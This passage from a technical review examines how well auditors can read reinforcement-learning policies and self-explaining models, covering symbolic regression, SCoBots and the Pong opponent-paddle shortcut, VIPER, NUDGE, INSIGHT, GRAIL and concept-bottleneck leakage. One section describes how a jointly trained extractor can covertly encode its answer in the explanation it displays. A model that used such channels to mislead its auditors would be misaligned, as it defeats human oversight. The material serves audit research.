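| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a constraint, the network predicted accelerations well, but its messages had almost no linear relation to the forces, so the graph structure alone did not make the network readable.

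The next step was symbolic regression, a search that combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division into formulas and keeps those that fit well and are short. For a spring in two dimensions, it found that the largest message component was approximately

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the total distance. Apart from rounding and a tiny constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring with a natural length of 1 exerts a force proportional to (Δx, Δy)(1 − 1/r), so the network had learned the spring law, measured along one particular direction. In a controlled comparison of eight simulations, symbolic regression recovered the correct law in all eight when the researchers limited the size of the messages, in six with the sparsity penalty, and in none without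 a constraint.

The method works because forces add up. Let fₖ be the true force from one neighbour and e′ₖ the corresponding message, and ignore mass. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, then with a single neighbour

fₖ = φᵛ(e′ₖ)

and with several neighbours

Σ fₖ = φᵛ(Σ e′ₖ)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Σ φᵛ(e′ₖ) = φᵛ(Σ e′ₖ)

φᵛ therefore has to be linear in the messages. If messages also have no more dimensions than forces, φᵛ can be inverted, so every message must be a linear transformation of the true force. With 100 numbers per message, however, φᵛ can discard most of what it receives, so the messages may contain almost anything.

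Dividing the problem also makes the search for a formula feasible. If a law consists of two functions, each with a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations. Cranmer and colleagues found nothing meaningful when they applied the same search directly to the particle data, without a graph network.

For charged particles in three dimensions, the network with the sparsity penalty predicted accelerations better than the versions with small or unconstrained messages, but the R² for its messages was 0.002. An auditor therefore can't assume that a network's messages are readable just because it has a sparsity penalty and predicts accurately.

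Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known answer, predicting how dense the matter is around clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. Only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand. They then repeated the training without the densest fifth of the clumps and tested on the clumps they had left out. The graph network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

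This is a success for science, but it complicates an audit. The network and its formula had such different errors on the dense clumps that their predictions must often have differed. Someone who used the formula to predict the network's behavior there would often have been wrong, even though the formula was derived from the network's messages. To benefit from the formula, the developer would have to use it in place of the network.

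### Would this work for a policy?

None of these simulations contains an agent that chooses actions, and reinforcement learning lacks several conditions that helped Cranmer and colleagues. They could compare messages with the true forces, but there are no known correct values to compare a policy's messages with. Their inputs were named quantities such as mass and distance, whereas symbolic regression on slots would produce formulas in unnamed variables.

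The mathematical argument also depends on the output being a sum of separate contributions, and an action usually isn't one. For example, the agent that jumps whenever an enemy is close jumps only once when two enemies are close. The function that turns the summed messages into this decision is nonlinear, so the messages need not take a recognizable form, even if they are small.

A designer could build the sum into the policy. Cranmer and colleagues did this for physics in another model, which computes the total energy of a system as a sum of one term per particle and one per pair. The equivalent for a policy would be to compute the logit of each action a as

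logit(a) = hₐ(x₀) + Σⱼ gₐ(x₀, xⱼ)

where x₀ describes the agent and xⱼ another object. Each message would then be an object's exact contribution to an action's logit. An auditor could plot the contribution of an enemy to "jump" at every distance, and fit a formula to the curve. The jumping agent would fit this design, because a second enemy would simply make the jump more certain.

But such a policy could not learn to approach a coin only when no enemy is in the way, because the coin's contribution would have to depend on the enemy's position. More rounds of messages would remove this limit, but each message would then depend on several objects, so the auditor could no longer read the contributions one pair at a time.

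## Policies that decide from named objects and relations

An if-then rule can refer to several objects at once, so an agent's response to a coin can depend on whether an enemy is in the way, as in "if an enemy is within 20 pixels, jump, and otherwise walk to the coin". Several groups have built agents that decide this way, using named quantities. Delfosse and colleagues built SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) and, by reading their decisions, found a previously unreported shortcut in the Atari game Pong.

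### From a list of objects to a decision tree

A SCoBot's policy is a chain of three functions:

π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s)))

The function ω turns recent frames s into a list of objects, including each object's previous position. Then μ computes relations such as distance and speed from the list, and ρ uses the resulting numbers to choose an action.

People write the functions in μ, so an auditor can look up what every number means. In Skiing, for example, one path through the tree to "right" requires the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag to be more than 15 pixels.

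Delfosse and colleagues first trained ρ as a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, using reinforcement learning for 20 million frames. They then distilled it into a decision tree.

The trees depended on the relation functions much more than the networks did. Without them, the trees did worse on 6 of 9 Atari games, while the networks did significantly worse only on Seaquest. A network can subtract one coordinate from another in its first layer, but each branch of an ordinary decision tree compares a single number with a threshold. If the tree receives the vertical distance between ball and paddle, it needs one branch to decide whether the ball is higher. If it receives only the two heights, it has to approximate the answer, for example by checking whether each height is above 100, then whether each is above 110, and so on. An auditor would have to recognize a simple comparison in dozens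 of branches.

### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

For the distillation, Delfosse and colleagues used VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to make policies easier to verify. It works in rounds:

1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state together with the network's action.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to the record.
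3. The tree plays. VIPER adds the states it reaches to the record, labelled with the action the network would have taken there.
4. VIPER fits a new tree to the larger record and returns to step 3. After the last round it keeps the best tree.

Step 3 is necessary because a tree that makes one small mistake soon reaches positions that the network never visited. If the record contained only the network's own games, the tree would have no examples for those positions.

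VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong move is costly. It draws each state s from the record with a probability proportional to

ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward the network expects if it follows its own policy, and the second term is the value of the worst action. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and every move is worth between 0.95 and 0.96. The weight is then 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the right move might be worth 0.9 and the worst −0.8, which gives a weight of 1.7. VIPER would draw the second state 170 times as often.

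Some networks, including those in SCoBots, output action probabilities but not action values. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the action value. It therefore fits the tree mainly to states where the network gives one action a much higher probability than another, whether or not the choice has much effect on reward.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played Pong from the screen into a 769-node tree, and the tree got a perfect score of 21. An older algorithm without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Even 769 nodes are a lot to read, and a tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757.

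A tree that is too large to read may still be easy for a computer to check. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. They wanted to prove that it never misses, so they asked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within

t = ⌈2 × height / minimum vertical speed⌉

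steps, which is 40 for a screen of height 20 and a minimum speed of 1. Within each region between the tree's thresholds, both the policy and the physics of the game are linear. The question therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities, and standard software can search it for a starting position that leads to a miss.

The software found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one branch at the top of the tree that chose a safer action there, ran the check again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the copying had introduced this fault, but they could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

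Such a proof is worth more to an auditor than any number of test games, because it covers every permitted starting position. However, it requires the equations that govern the environment. Bastani and colleagues did not have these for the real Atari game, so they checked only how far the inputs could change before the action changed. This check took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network with the same inputs, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four states and had not finished after an hour in a fifth.

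### The Pong shortcut

In Atari Pong, the agent moves one paddle and a built-in program moves the other. Scores range from −21 to 21. A SCoBot that received the full list of objects averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for a flat agent and 14.6 for a human player, so the scores gave no reason to suspect a fault.

Delfosse and colleagues then found that the path through the tree to a particular move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. To find out why this worked, they examined the opponent's movements and found that its paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 99.6 percent, and the Spearman correlation,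 which compares only their rank order, was 99.5 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable indicator of the ball's height.

The flat agents' saliency maps did not reveal this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that had learned the game properly.

Delfosse and colleagues next tested both kinds of agent on NoEnemy, a version of Pong in which the opponent keeps playing but is invisible. Both fell to about the level of random play. The researchers repaired the SCoBot by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play NoEnemy.

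Removing the opponent from the object list guarantees that the policy cannot respond to the opponent's position, provided that no remaining number in the list depends on the opponent. Few other repairs offer such a guarantee. To do the same for a flat agent, someone would have to erase the opponent from every training frame. The new agent could still have learned a different shortcut, though.

### What the tree showed and what changing the game showed

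The tree and the altered game support different conclusions. The tree is the SCoBot's policy, so if no branch on a path tests the ball, the action at the end of that path does not depend on the ball. An auditor can establish this by reading the tree, without an experiment, if the object list is correct.

The drop in score when the opponent is hidden is limited evidence that the tree relied on seeing it. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) explain in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* that the SCoBots software assigns zero values to missing objects. When the opponent disappears, the tree therefore loses a cue and also receives false values, and either could ruin its play.

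The tree is not evidence about the flat agents, which were separate networks with different inputs and might have learned to follow the ball. Their behaviour in the altered game showed that they relied on the opponent. Hiding the opponent also gives a flat agent unfamiliar frames, so a second variation, LazyEnemy, is a cleaner test. Blüml and colleagues built it by finding the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball flies towards the agent, they keep resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent remains visible but its height no longer follows the ball.

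Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, compared six kinds of input on these variations. Four were masked images, in which everything except the moving objects is blank. All the agents were ordinary neural networks without a readable decision rule.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | 21.00 | −4.38 | Not given |
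| Objects with their original appearance | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Objects as white boxes | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes coloured by class | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| A separate image for each class | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of object properties | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The agent with the whole screen lost to the lazy opponent but still won many points, so it probably relied only partly on the opponent's paddle. The agent with the object list lost every point. In a list, the opponent's height and the ball's height are both single numbers and equally easy to use. The agents with masked images coped much better, although they could also see the opponent. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks responding strongly to things that are close together in an image, as the ball and the agent's own paddle are when the ball matters most. They add that the benefit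 is inconsistent across games. For example, changing how the cars behave in Freeway still caused a large drop in performance.

These results separate robustness from readability, two benefits that people often attribute to objects. The agents with masked images were the most robust in Pong, but an auditor could not read their decisions. The object list made the shortcut worse, but the shortcut was easy to see once a tree used the list.

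Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) state in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that reasoning over objects does not break correlations between them. Their own method, which uses symbolic regression to find formulas for how the game's memory changes from one step to the next, had the same problem. In Pong, it used the ball's vertical speed as the paddle's speed, because the two almost always match and the true rule, which compares the positions of ball and paddle, is more complicated. A search for short formulas arrives at the simple wrong rule for the same reason that an agent does, and more data from normal play would not correct it. They suggest changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the paddle's movement changes directly.

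Reading the tree at the object level suggested that the ball might not matter, which gave the researchers a hypothesis to test and a reason to hide one particular object. The saliency maps had also marked the opponent's paddle, but together with everything else that mattered in the game.

The tree's inputs also matter. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted in 2018 received seven numbers describing the ball and the agent's own paddle, but none describing the opponent. It still matched the perfect score of a network that played from the screen. That network may well have relied on the opponent's position, as similar networks did when Delfosse and colleagues tested them. The tree could have copied its moves anyway, because the ball's height is an almost perfect substitute for the opponent's. If the network did rely on the opponent, anyone using the tree to explain it would have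 wrongly concluded that it follows the ball. Comparing the tree's actions with the network's in normal play would hardly have revealed the error.

### Repairing the reward in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the designers' reward was at fault. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. Delfosse and colleagues show a path through an unguided SCoBot's tree in this situation, but the tree was hardly necessary to notice this, since anyone watching the agent could see that it never climbed.

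The named objects were more useful for the repair. The researchers rewarded the agent for moving horizontally in the direction that leads onwards on each floor, and gave it a smaller reward for moving up. This took only a few lines of code because the agent's position was already available as a number. The guided agent completed the level in every test and averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for the unguided one. The researchers had also removed some of the guided agent's features and actions by hand, so the added reward may not account for the whole improvement in score.

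The same approach almost failed in Skiing, where the player must pass between pairs of flags. When Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for downhill speed, the agent averaged −6,530, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human. Named quantities make it easier to write a new reward, but someone still has to check how the agent behaves under it.

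### When the agent has to find the objects itself

All of these SCoBots received their objects from the game's memory through OCAtari, so the results show what an auditor can read when the object list is almost perfect. To simulate a worse detector, Delfosse and colleagues dropped objects with a probability of 5 percent and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to object positions. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as those trained without it on every game except Kangaroo.

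The test used only the neural versions of the agents, so it provides little evidence about how well the trees would handle noise. A network can average over several related numbers, but a tree may switch to a different branch when one number crosses a threshold. The noise was also random, but real detectors often make the same mistake repeatedly.

Grandien and colleagues built a version that learns to find objects from pixels without labels. Their detector combines SPACE, an object-discovery network, with extra training that uses the motion of objects between frames. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into classes, and a tracker matches them from one frame to the next. In Skiing, this system classified many trees on the slope as the player. An agent trained on its output could have a clear rule about "the player" that often referred to a tree.

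The researchers tested complete agents in Pong and Boxing. They distilled the networks into if-then rules that vote on the action, instead of using VIPER. The table gives the best five-game average score among the configurations they tried.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, objects from the game | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Rules, objects from the game | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
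| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Flat agent | 16.4 | 90.3 |

Learning the objects lowered performance only slightly in Pong. In Boxing, it lowered performance far more than replacing the network with rules did, although the detector had scored slightly better there than in Pong. A good detection score evidently does not guarantee that the detector's errors are harmless to the policy.

Even in Pong, the rules distilled from a network that used learned objects worked well only after the researchers had removed features by hand. With the full set of features, the network scored 16.8 and the rules scored −7.6. Choosing which features to remove takes knowledge of the game, and a person who removes the wrong one could remove the evidence of a shortcut.

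### Weighted logic rules

NUDGE, which Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) presented in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, uses logical rules with variables. One of its test games is GetOut, where the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. In plain notation, one rule for that game is

jump(X) if agent(X) and enemy(Y) and close(X, Y)

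The variable Y can stand for any enemy, so the same rule applies in a level with one enemy or five. A SCoBot's tree instead refers to specific positions in its list, such as the first or second enemy.

The conditions in NUDGE are not simply true or false. Each has a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent is 0.8 sure that one object is the player, 0.6 sure that another is an enemy, and 0.3 sure that they are close. If it multiplies these values as a soft version of "and", the rule supports jumping with a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. When several rules support the same action, with strengths v₁ to vₙ after weighting, NUDGE combines them into one score,

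score(a) = γ log Σᵢ exp(vᵢ/γ)

which is close to the largest of the strengths when γ is small. A softmax over the scores gives the probability of each action.

To find the rules, NUDGE starts from very general ones, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the candidates whose actions agree best with those of a trained network, after correcting for rules that apply almost everywhere. For instance, "jump if there is an enemy" would apply throughout GetOut, while adding the condition "close" gives a rule that applies mainly when the network jumps. NUDGE then adjusts the weights of the surviving rules through reinforcement learning, using its own experience of the game rather than the network's actions.

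An auditor has to read the weights as well as the rules. Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules of trained agents but set every weight to 1. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, the average score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play. Someone who read only the rules could not have predicted this drop.

The best evidence that the rules are faithful comes from editing them. In a game called 3Fishes, the agent has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. In a variation, colour shows which fish is dangerous. The researchers replaced the condition "is bigger" with "has the same colour", and without any retraining the agent scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for an unmodified neural agent. They had correctly predicted from reading a rule how editing it would change the agent's behaviour, and few explanations of agents have passed such a direct test. The result doesn't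 show that NUDGE adapts better by itself, because a person made the edit.

People have to supply the vocabulary for NUDGE's rules. NUDGE cannot learn a rule about oxygen in Seaquest unless someone has defined a condition such as "oxygen is low", and each condition needs its own function to compute its value. For two Atari games, Asterix and Freeway, experts also supervised the choice of rules. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that the method works fully only if the vocabulary is expressive enough.

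### Equations over coordinates

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, reduced the need for a hand-written vocabulary. Their agent, INSIGHT, learns equations whose variables are object coordinates. To teach it to find the objects, they ran existing segmentation and tracking models on about 10,000 frames per game and trained a small network to predict the object positions those models produced.

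The policy is a network whose units compute squares, cubes, products and sums instead of the usual activation functions. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, and the remaining terms form a short equation for each action's logit. A policy this restricted explores poorly, so during training an ordinary neural policy plays the game and the equations learn to copy it.

INSIGHT matched or nearly matched a comparable neural agent on all nine Atari games in the study. It averaged 20.9 in Pong and 409.6 in Breakout, while the neural agent averaged 20.4 and 259.6. Luo and colleagues also ran NUDGE on several of these games, and it scored poorly (−7.2 in Pong, for example). They had adapted its vocabulary from a different game, so its low scores partly reflect how much NUDGE depends on suitable conditions.

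INSIGHT was developed by a separate group and learned its objects from pixels, but in Pong it learned a shortcut like the one in SCoBots. In one example, its decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball. This gradient-based analysis is weaker evidence than a test with a hidden or lazy opponent, but it suggests that the shortcut is not limited to one design.

The equations are harder to interpret than rules. Luo and colleagues gave the equations to GPT-4 and asked it to explain them in ordinary language. GPT-4 correctly said that the opponent's height matters for the decision to stay still. It also said that the agent is less likely to move up when its own paddle is already moving up. That follows from one intermediate quantity in the equations, but another also depends on the paddle and may have the opposite effect. In a second explanation, GPT-4 got the paddle's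 direction of movement wrong, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated. The explanations are much easier to read, but an auditor would have to check each statement against the equations.

The variables can also be inaccurate. For the objects that the Pong policy used, the average error was about 1.3 percent of the screen's width or height. In Freeway, it was about 15 percent, yet the agent scored 32.7, better than a human. A variable named after a car may therefore be far from the car's real position, and the equation can still work if the number is useful in some other way. Further training with rewards reduced the errors for relevant objects in Pong, Freeway, BeamRider, Enduro and Space Invaders. An auditor should still compare the predicted coordinates with the screen before trusting an equation that contains them.

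### Learning what "left of" means

More recent agents try to remove some of the remaining manual work. BlendRL, a successor to NUDGE, combines a logical policy with a standard neural policy that takes pixels as input, so the readable rules account for only part of each decision. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) extends BlendRL to learn the meaning of its relations while playing.

Even a simple relation means different things in different games. In Seaquest, the player is "left of" a diver whenever its horizontal position is further left. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder is useful only when the player is on the same floor as the ladder. In Skiing, the relevant position is relative to the midpoint between two flags. For earlier agents, people had to write a separate function for each case.

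GRAIL starts from a general definition of each relation generated by a language model. During training, one term in the objective rewards the agent for scoring well, and another keeps each relation close to its general definition. The agent cannot adapt the relation to the game if the second term is too strong, but if the term is too weak, the relation can become meaningless to people while remaining useful to the agent.

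Shindo and colleagues plotted where the learned relations were active. In Kangaroo, "left of" was active in horizontal bands along the floors. In Skiing, it was active in a diagonal region above each flag, apparently because the player has to start turning before reaching it. Both patterns make sense, but neither quite matches the usual meaning of "left of". An auditor who reads "go right if left of the flag" in the Skiing policy therefore needs the plot to know when the rule applies. With hand-written functions, the auditor could read the definition in the code.

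Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, involve a person during training. Their agent, RAEL, estimates action values with a collection of decision trees over relations. After each round of training, it finds the state where it is least certain what to do and asks an expert for advice. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

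which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In Seaquest, for example, the expert might be shown a state with two divers and little oxygen, and recommend moving up. The expert can also specify that only the low oxygen matters, so that the advice applies in every such state. RAEL treats advice as a preference and can depart from it if the rewards suggest otherwise.

This makes good use of an expert's time, but it would probably miss a shortcut like the one in Pong. Copying the opponent's paddle works as long as that paddle follows the ball, so the agent's entropy would stay low in the states where an auditor would want to check what it was following.

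## When a built-in explanation does not explain

An auditor can learn how an agent acts from a decision tree or a set of rules only if nothing outside it influences the action and each quantity in it represents what its name describes. Building the explanation into the architecture doesn't ensure either condition. Training rewards a correct answer or a high score, and a network can often achieve that even when the part people read has little influence on the result.

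### Explanations that encode the answer

Some of the clearest failures come from self-explaining graph networks. Such a network classifies graphs, for instance molecules that may or may not cause mutations, and marks the part of the graph that supposedly led to its answer. An extractor e sees the whole graph G and selects a small subgraph R. A classifier g then sees only R:

R = e(G), answer = g(R)

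*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that R may not contain the reason for the answer, even though the classifier sees nothing else. Training adjusts the extractor and the classifier together, so the extractor can learn to compute the answer from the whole graph and pass it to the classifier through its choice of R.

In their toy dataset, each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The correct answer is "yes" if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph has the green and violet nodes, so their presence gives no information about the answer. Yet a network can be right every time if its extractor selects the violet node when blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise, and its classifier answers "yes" to violet and "no" to green. A user would see the violet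 node given as the reason for "yes", but not the red and blue nodes that decided it. If the extractor and classifier both swapped green and violet, the network would be just as accurate but give the opposite explanations.

Azzolin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for five published designs. They assume that every graph has one correct answer, that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections, and that every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each possible answer. A network that only ever displays those nodes can then reach the best possible value of its training objective, so the objective does not favour a faithful explanation over this one.

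The theorem proves that such networks exist, but training may not find them. To test whether it does, Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs (GSAT, SMGNN and DIR) in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured small explanations. The last column of the table shows how many explanations failed their strict test of sufficiency.

| Task | Design | Accuracy | Examples of what it highlighted | Explanations rejected |
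|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 86.8% |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit | 2.4% |
| Review sentences | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words | 49.5% |
| Review sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% |

SMGNN highlighted meaningful words in one task and empty background in another, so an auditor needs to check a design's explanations on each task. DIR's result is less typical because the researchers had cut the share of the graph it could display from 60 to 10 percent. Developers can also deliberately make a model give irrelevant explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy, so an auditor should not trust a supplier's built-in explanations without checking them.

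Older tests of sufficiency miss many of these cases because each changes the graph in only one way. Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, the answer is "no", and the explanation is the green node. This explanation passes two such tests. If a tester deletes everything except the green node, red and blue are tied at zero, the extractor selects green again, and the answer remains "no". If the tester deletes only edges, the node counts and the answer don't change.

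The extension sufficiency test, or EST, considers every graph G′ that contains R and lies within G:

EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here d measures how much two answers differ. One such G′ keeps the green, violet and blue nodes and drops the red ones. Blue is then in the majority, the extractor switches to violet, and the answer flips, which shows that the explanation is insufficient.

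A large graph has too many possible G′ to test them all, so Azzolin and colleagues sampled 50 changes per graph. On toy networks that they knew gave irrelevant explanations, EST rejected only about half of the explanations, and about 65 percent with more samples. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. EST can also reject a faithful explanation because G′ is unlike anything in the training data. It cannot detect superfluous material either, so GSAT passed on the review sentences by highlighting each sentence in full.

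Even a small explanation that isn't a code can be too vague to identify the rule. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) compare a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edge with one that checks whether every node has an edge. For a triangle, both output "yes", and a single edge is enough to reproduce that output. The two classifiers have the same smallest explanations for every graph on which they agree, so an auditor who read all of those explanations couldn't tell which rule was in use. The training objectives of several common designs favour these smallest explanations.

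In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an additional check that takes little computation. They feed a network its own explanation as a new input and see whether it selects the same edges again. On data with known correct explanations, the edges that changed were mostly irrelevant ones. When the researchers favoured short explanations so strongly that accuracy fell to 81 percent, the relevant edges became unstable too. In the toy example, this check would detect the problem for only one of the two colours. Given the violet node alone, the extractor would try to select green, because red and blue are tied at zero, but it would also select green again when given the green node alone.

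### Could an agent do the same?

This evidence comes from graph classification experiments, none of which involved an agent. The mechanism could still arise in an agent that selects objects before it acts, if the selecting part sees more of the scene than it passes on and is trained together with the part that chooses the action. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible selections from five objects, more than enough to encode the 18 joystick actions of an Atari console. Many games also have recurring items that could serve as signals, such as the score display and the player's character.

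The slot-based agent STICA scores each object's relevance before choosing an action, but these scores might be misleading. Even if STICA scored each slot separately, a slot that also contained information about other objects could receive a high score for reasons that its mask doesn't show. Attention weights could be misleading in the same way when the network that computes them has information about the whole scene.

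The effect may also be weaker in agents. The theorem assumes one correct answer per input, but several actions are often equally good, and rewards may arrive long after the action that earned them. Both could make a precise code harder to learn. The graph results therefore justify testing agents that select objects, but they don't show how often such agents fail.

Some designs avoid the problem because they have no learned selector. A SCoBot's decision tree receives the complete list of objects and relations, and its branches determine which ones matter. A mask drawn for a frozen agent, as in VisionMask, is also less exposed to the problem, because the agent cannot learn to interpret a code in the mask.

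### Named quantities with unnamed contents

A learned quantity in a concept bottleneck can contain more than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

I(y; ĉ | c)

which is the information about the answer y that the continuous estimates ĉ provide when the corresponding yes-or-no values c are already known.

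In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. They trained one network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then used these two probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept values were always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

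The difference came from the decimals in the first network's probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first network might give the 9 a 0.02 probability of being a 4 and the 0 a probability of 0.0001. Both values mean "not a 4", but the second network can use the gap between them to tell a 9 from a 0.

How developers train the two parts affects how much can leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three procedures:

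- In independent training, the decision part learns from the true concept values, so it never has a chance to learn what the decimals of the estimates reveal.
- In sequential training, developers train the concept part first, then train the decision part on its estimates. Mahinpei and colleagues used this procedure for the digits, so it evidently doesn't prevent leakage.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the concept part can change its estimates to pass on whatever helps the decision.

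Mahinpei and colleagues show how much joint training can smuggle through. Their task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. If both are positive the answer is "yes", if neither is positive it is "no", and if exactly one is positive the third number decides. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases have exactly one positive concept, so a quarter of all pairs are ties, and the best possible AUC from the two true concepts is

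1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875

The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have contained information about the third number. Each of them predicted that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75. An auditor reading the bottleneck would have seen only two familiar names, with no sign of the third number. Rounding the concepts to yes or no helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can jointly capture a surprising amount about an image.

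*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested for leakage in reinforcement learning agents that had learned their concepts jointly with their policies. The test replaced the agents' concept estimates with the true values from the environment at every step. The average reward fell slightly, which suggests a little leakage. But the replacement also corrected any mistaken estimates, which should have raised the reward, so removing leaked information may have lowered the reward by more than the net drop.

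*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not necessarily a fault, because named concepts rarely cover everything a task requires and a model without leakage is often too inaccurate to use. With 22 concepts for recognizing bird species, a leaky model that also used 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for a model without leakage. The leaky model also responded well when people corrected its concepts, because it had been trained with corrected values. Some leaky models trained without them hardly responded to corrections.

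Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights behind each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, so the leaky model seems to use its named concepts in a similar way. But an accuracy gap of almost 26 percentage points suggests that many of its answers depend on the unnamed numbers, and that an auditor who reads only the concepts would predict the wrong species for those answers. This is a serious problem in an audit, though it may be acceptable in a bird guide that people can correct.

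*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga gives for harmless leakage don't guarantee that correcting a concept helps. Suppose a policy estimates an enemy's distance as 2 pixels too short, and an unnamed number adds those 2 pixels back. If someone corrects the distance, the unnamed number still adds 2 pixels, so the policy acts as if the enemy were 2 pixels too far away. Verghese and colleagues found more of this harm when the named concepts were less complete. Training a model to handle a fully corrected set of concepts did not reliably prevent harm when people corrected only some of them.

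SCoBots leave much less room for leakage, because training cannot change their hand-written relation functions or an object list read from the game's memory. With a learned detector, the fixed functions still limit leakage, but they would pass on anything hidden in the coordinates. The equation-based agent INSIGHT is more prone to leakage, because its coordinates are continuous and training with rewards adjusts the network that predicts them. The large errors in the car positions it predicts in Freeway, for instance, might contain information that the policy uses. Even without leakage, a policy can rely on a shortcut, as the SCoBot's tree in Pong did when it used the opponent's correctly reported height.

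### Side channels

Some developers deliberately let an agent base its decisions on unnamed information as well as named concepts. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained robots to play tag using concepts such as which opponent to chase and whether that opponent was within range. In one version, the policy also received a residual, a set of unnamed numbers for whatever the concepts left out. People could correct a mistaken concept while the robots played, but not the residual.

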